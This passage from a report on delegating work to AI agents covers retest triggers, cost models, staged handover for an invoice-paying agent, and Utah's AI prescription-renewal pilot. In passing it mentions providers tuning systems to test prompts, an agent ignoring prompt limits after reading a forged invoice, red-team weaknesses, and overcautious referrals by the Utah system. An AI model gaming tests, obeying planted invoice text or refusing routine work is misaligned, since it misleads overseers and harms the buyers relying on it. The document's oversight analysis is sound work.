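- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the retrieval system, the routing or the tools. The provider must record and disclose the change within a fixed time.

They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours matter most. They also warn that providers may tune their systems to the test prompts, and suggest changing the prompts regularly.

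A buyer can use the same events to decide when to test, though it can't impose these duties on a provider. For the wholesaler, component changes and drift are reasons for a short check, and a measured loss of ability is a reason for a full retest. The wholesaler also needs a rule for stopping payments, because money may be leaving the account while it tests.

The short check could be a sequential test designed to distinguish a 98 per cent success rate from 96 per cent. It would take about 210 runs on average if nothing had changed and 240 if the rate had fallen to 96 per cent. The wholesaler would add 100 runs on forged invoices with changed bank accounts, bringing the total cost to about $155 to $170.

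| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new month begins | Short check |
| The vendor reports a change to a prompt, filter, tool or the retrieval system, or the agent's card shows a new version | Short check |
| A model detector raises an alarm, or the share of invoices sent to clerks moves by three standard errors | Short check |
| Two short checks in a row find a fall | Full retest |
| The vendor announces a new model or a rebuilt scaffold, or a year has passed since the last full retest | Full retest |
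| The agent pays six or more of the 100 forged invoices | Halt, then full retest |
| The agent sends real money to an account that isn't on file, or the wholesaler learns that the vendor has already replaced the model | Halt, then full retest |

Repeating a failed monthly check before paying $4,500 for a full retest cuts false alarms from 0.6 to 0.03 a year. If performance has fallen to 96 per cent, the repeat also lowers the chance of catching the fall in any one month from 80 per cent to 64 per cent, though the chance of catching it within two months is still 87 per cent.

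The limit of six paid forgeries is set for an agent that paid 2 per cent of the forged invoices in the original test. If that rate hasn't changed, the agent would reach the limit in about one check in 60, or once in five years of monthly checks. It would reach the limit in 94 per cent of checks if the rate had risen to 10 per cent.

During a halt, clerks take over all the payments, which costs about $440 a day. A week's halt costs about $3,100, much less than one $50,000 payment to a fraudster. The wholesaler can avoid most halts if the vendor keeps the old version running while the new one is being tested. Chishti calls this kind of safeguard a compatibility gate, which blocks an update until it meets the buyer's standards.

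### How US regulators handle updates to medical AI

Makers of medical software face a similar problem when they want to retrain a product that a regulator has already reviewed. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI software, issued in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, a manufacturer that follows the protocol can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

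The wholesaler could put a similar plan in its contract with the vendor. The vendor might be free to update filters and reword prompts as long as the agent still succeeded on at least 97 per cent of an agreed set of invoices and the vendor sent the wholesaler the results. A new model or a new payment tool would need the wholesaler's approval first. Both sides would agree which changes matter before either had a reason to call a particular change minor.

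The comparison has limits. The FDA makes manufacturers responsible for testing and can act against one that ignores its plan, whereas a small buyer can rely only on its contract. A device maker also generally controls the software it retrains, but the invoice agent's vendor may depend on another company's model and so be unable to promise that the model won't change.

The European Union's approach to general-purpose AI helps the wholesaler less. The European Commission's guidelines set an approximate threshold for a substantial modification, but define it as an amount of computing power. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold applies mainly to further training and doesn't address many changes to the surrounding system. A vendor could rewrite the agent's prompt or replace its supplier search without coming near the threshold.

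## Deciding how much work to hand over

Once the wholesaler has test results and a way to notice changes, it must decide which invoices the agent should handle and how much of its work a clerk should check. The wholesaler can't settle this with a general standard, such as the 99.9 per cent that Rabanser and colleagues propose for high-stakes work, because an acceptable failure rate depends on how much each failure costs.

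### Comparing expected costs

For a single job, the expected costs of the two arrangements are

clerk alone = w + qh

agent = a + r + p[(1 − d)h + df].

Here w is the cost of the clerk's work and q is the clerk's failure rate. For the agent, a is the price, p is the failure rate, r is the cost of reviewing its work, and d is the chance that the reviewer catches a failure. A failure that gets through costs h, and one that the reviewer catches costs f to correct. Without review, r and d are zero.

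Suppose an ordinary mistake, such as paying a genuine supplier the wrong amount, costs $60 to fix afterwards, and clerks make one on 1 per cent of invoices. A clerk's five minutes cost $3.33, so the clerk alone costs $3.93 per invoice, including mistakes. The agent costs 50 cents, and correcting a mistake before payment takes another five minutes of a clerk's time.

| Cost per invoice | Agent fails on 2% | Agent fails on 4% | Agent fails on 10% |
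|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $1.70 | $2.90 | $6.50 |
| One-minute review that catches 70% of mistakes | $1.57 | $1.98 | $3.20 |
| Five-minute recheck that catches 95% | $3.96 | $4.08 | $4.45 |

Without review, the agent is cheaper than the clerk only if it fails on fewer than 5.7 per cent of invoices. The wholesaler would expect to save $8,900 a month based on the agent's test score of 98 per cent, but would lose $10,300 a month at the live success rate of 90 per cent. The one-minute review pays for itself whenever the agent fails on more than about 1.7 per cent of invoices, and would make even the 90 per cent agent worth using.

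The wholesaler could also review only some of the invoices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works out the best share of actions to leave unreviewed when errors can spread. Let u be that share, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β how much errors spread through later unreviewed actions. The cost per action is (1 − u)c + uh(1 + βu). If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review everything when h exceeds c and nothing when it doesn't. If they do spread and h is below c, the best share to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), capped at 1.

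With β = 1.5 and harm equal to 0.3 of the review cost, the agent should take 78 per cent of its actions without review. If the harm is a third of that cost, the figure drops to 67 per cent, so the answer is quite sensitive to a number the buyer has to guess. The formula also assumes that review catches every error. If the wholesaler's agent could edit supplier records, errors would spread, since one wrong account number would misdirect every later payment to that supplier. Removing the agent's permission to edit those records is probably better than calculating β.

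### Why irreversible work needs more evidence

The agent saves $2.83 per invoice in labour. If paying a fraudster costs $50,000 and clerks never do it, one such payment in 17,600 invoices cancels the saving. By the rule of three, showing that the agent does better than this would take about 53,000 clean runs on different invoices, more than the wholesaler handles in a year. For the $60 mistake, showing that the agent stays below the 5.7 per cent limit would take only about 50 clean runs.

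The evidence a company needs therefore grows in proportion to the cost of a failure, and faster if a single large loss could bankrupt it. When mistakes are reversible, a company can also afford to learn from live work. Ten wrong amounts cost the wholesaler $600, and it learns from them where the agent goes wrong.

A buyer can make some irreversible work reversible, or at least cap the loss. If the wholesaler holds each payment for a day before releasing it, a clerk has time to cancel a wrong one. If the agent can pay no more than $500 on any invoice, it can lose about one payment in 176 before the saving disappears, and 530 clean runs would be enough. The payment software has to enforce the cap, because the agent might ignore a limit in its prompt after reading a forged invoice. The software should also limit the daily total, or a fraudster could send a hundred small invoices.

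### Weighing test evidence against live evidence

Suppose the agent succeeds in 990 of 1,000 tests, each on a different invoice, and then in 36 of its first 40 live jobs. If its live success rate were 99 per cent, four or more failures in 40 jobs would occur less than once in 1,000 times. Almost certainly, either the live work is harder than the tests or the agent is behaving differently. Combining the results would hide this, because 1,026 successes in 1,040 is still about 99 per cent.

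One remedy is to count each test as a fraction of a live job. Statisticians who use older data in this way call the method a power prior. At a weight of one tenth, the 990 successes and ten failures count as 99 successes and one failure. The calculation also needs a starting assumption. A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely at first, which has the same effect as adding one success and one failure. The estimate from the tests is then

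(99 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 98.0 per cent.

After the 40 live jobs it becomes

(99 + 36 + 1)/(100 + 40 + 2) = 95.8 per cent.

With undiscounted tests, the estimate would still be 98.6 per cent. That implies about 58 mistakes in a month of 4,000 invoices, compared with about 169 under the discounted estimate. The discounted figures also give a roughly 18 per cent chance that the agent's failure rate is above the 5.7 per cent limit, so the wholesaler has good reason to check more live jobs before it drops the review.

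The weight given to each test is a judgement, but past differences between test and live success rates can inform it. If the typical difference is g, even unlimited testing leaves an uncertainty of about g in the live rate. A sample of p(1 − p)/g² live jobs, where p is the tested success rate, would leave the same uncertainty, so the tests should count as no more than that many live jobs. If p is 99 per cent and g is one percentage point, the limit is 0.0099/0.0001, or about 100 jobs. A weight of one tenth for each of 1,000 tests therefore makes sense for a buyer that expects a difference of about one point.

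| Weight of each test | 1,000 tests count as | Typical gap this implies | Estimate before live work | Estimate after 36 successes in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 live jobs | None | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| 1/10 | 100 live jobs | About 1 point | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| 1/100 | 10 live jobs | About 3 points | 90.8% | 90.2% |

In the last row, the estimate before live work is low mostly because of the uniform prior, which ten jobs' worth of evidence can't outweigh by much. The choice of weight can change the decision, because the expected failure rate is below the 5.7 per cent limit at a weight of one tenth but well above it at one hundredth.

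Discounting test results widens the uncertainty but doesn't correct for tests that are consistently too easy. If the wholesaler's last three agents did two, three and four points worse in live work than in tests, the wholesaler should first subtract the average gap, three points, from the new agent's test score and then choose a weight based on how much the gaps varied. A buyer with no such history could start with a low weight and raise it if the first hundred or so live jobs agree with the tests. The weight should be zero for kinds of job that the tests left out. When the vendor replaces the model, the wholesaler should discount old live results too.

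### Handing over work in stages

Handing over work in stages lets a buyer collect evidence from real use while a mistake can still do little damage. The wholesaler might start with the 2,600 routine PDF invoices it receives each month.

| Stage | Invoices a month | Limit per payment | Clerk's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260, chosen at random | $500 | Every invoice, before payment |
| 2 | 1,300, chosen at random | $500 | Every invoice, the next day |
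| 3 | All 2,600 | $2,000 | A random 5 per cent |

Invoices above the limit go to a clerk. At every stage the agent can pay only accounts already on file and can't edit the supplier list. Delegation in the strict sense begins at stage 2.

The wholesaler should write down the conditions for handing over more work before it sees the results. It could require that a clerk find no more than eight mistakes in the first 260 invoices. An agent that fails on 5.7 per cent of invoices would meet this condition less than one time in twenty, while an agent that fails on 2 per cent would meet it about nine times in ten. The wholesaler can withdraw work after the same events that trigger a halt or a retest.

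The 5 per cent sample in stage 3 measures the agent's performance but catches few of its individual mistakes. If the agent fails on 2 per cent of invoices, it makes 52 mistakes a month, and the clerk sees two or three of them. If its failure rate rises to 10 per cent, the clerk should find about 13 and would probably notice the change. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring, and the wholesaler can use all three. The payment software enforces the limits continuously, a clerk checks the sample every month, and someone reads the full record of a run when a supplier complains about it.

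### Prescription renewals in Utah

The US state of Utah has used this approach for an AI system, built by the company Doctronic, that renews prescriptions. The pilot began in January 2026. Doctronic had compared its system with clinicians on 500 urgent-care cases conducted by telephone or video. The treatment plans agreed in 99.2 per cent of cases and the leading diagnoses in 81 per cent. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results persuaded the company's founders, who co-wrote the study, and impressed the state. But the study tested diagnosis and treatment, not renewals, so it is very weak evidence about the pilot.

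The signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

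The system can renew prescriptions only for drugs on an approved list, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't prescribe controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment. It must pass complicated cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Doctronic reports to the state every month, and either side can end the agreement at any time.

The conditions for handing over more work are the weakest part of the arrangement. The contract lists things to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before the second phase, but it gives no figure either. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent, assuming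 one renewal per patient.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the pilot's first five months of results. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

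The 97 per cent figure is generous because a second physician could overturn the first physician's doubts but never reviewed the approvals. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the job of checking its recommendations may have inclined them to agree. The state has started an independent review. Seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check on 10 per cent of cases, which would be much weaker than the full review in the contract.

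The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside red team had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, but the state judged that the safeguards greatly limited the risk to typical users.

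In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The physician review is a reasonable defence of the first phase, but it is little evidence of whether the second would be safe. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence (ACP). The state later removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

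Utah changed some of these terms in later pilots. Nolla Health's system began prescribing acne creams and gels in October 2026. Only the first 100 patients' prescriptions must be reviewed before they are issued. Those for the next 400 patients are reviewed weekly after issue, and from then on at least 10 per cent are checked each month. The shorter first phase fits the lower risk, since the most likely side effects are redness and peeling. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews, which partly answers the objection that a company's own doctors were reviewing its product. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two further pilots, for refills and pelvic floor therapy. Both companies need the regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight.

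### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI recommends most of these steps. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an organisation should first choose suitable uses for an agent and limit its autonomy and its access to tools and data. It should define when a person must approve an action, run baseline tests, and restrict the agent to approved services. These technical controls continue throughout the agent's life, and users need enough information to do their part. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the digital ministry (MDDI) calls the framework a living document and says guidelines for testing agents are still being developed.

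In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far mostly asked questions. It invited comments on the security of AI agents until 9 March 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST asked how organisations should validate agents, attack them in tests and manage changes before deployment, and how they should supervise agents, log their actions and respond to incidents afterwards.

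The same month, NIST (2026) published a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, based on three workshops and a literature review from 2025. It lists gaps and open questions, and records repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. A buyer can use these documents as a checklist but will have to choose its own sample sizes and pass marks.

### When review uses up the savings

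If people have to check the agent's work, delegation may save very little. In the wholesaler's case, the five-minute recheck costs more than having a clerk do the job alone, even when the agent fails on only 2 per cent of invoices. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a company can increase its agents' output without increasing its capacity to review it. Practitioners have described systems that produce large volumes of code while people still approve each change, but the volume doesn't show how carefully people read the code or whether the approval step changed any decision.

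A hurried review can be worse than none. If clerks catch only 20 per cent of mistakes instead of 70, an agent that fails on 4 per cent of invoices costs $3.11 per invoice with the one-minute review and $2.90 without it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that skimming is rational for a reviewer when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. It cites research in which people engaged more with checking when it was easier or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Nearly all of this research predates agents that work on long jobs.

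Extra checking also brings diminishing returns. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the chance of catching an error as 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where s is the effort spent on checking and α is how effective that effort is. With α = 1, one unit of effort catches 67 per cent of errors, two units catch 80 per cent and four catch 89 per cent. These figures are illustrative and don't come from measurements of real reviewers. In the model, the employer has more at stake than the worker who does the checking, so the worker may stop earlier than the employer would like.

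Field evidence is thin and mixed. On Taobao, chats suitable for the agent became shorter even though people took over most of them, but a shorter chat doesn't necessarily use less staff time. In Utah, physicians judged that 31 per cent of the cases the system referred to them were overly cautious referrals, or about nine in every 100 requests. Physicians would still have to handle such referrals after routine review ended. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no robust evidence of benefits after three months because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

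The wholesaler can measure how well its clerks catch mistakes by adding known ones to their queue. If they catch 35 of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 56 and 81 per cent. Showing the invoice, purchase order and delivery record side by side can make checking faster. The wholesaler can also save money by reserving careful review for the riskiest jobs. Fully rechecking the 40 invoices a month that list a changed bank account would cost about $133, compared with $13,300 for all 4,000.
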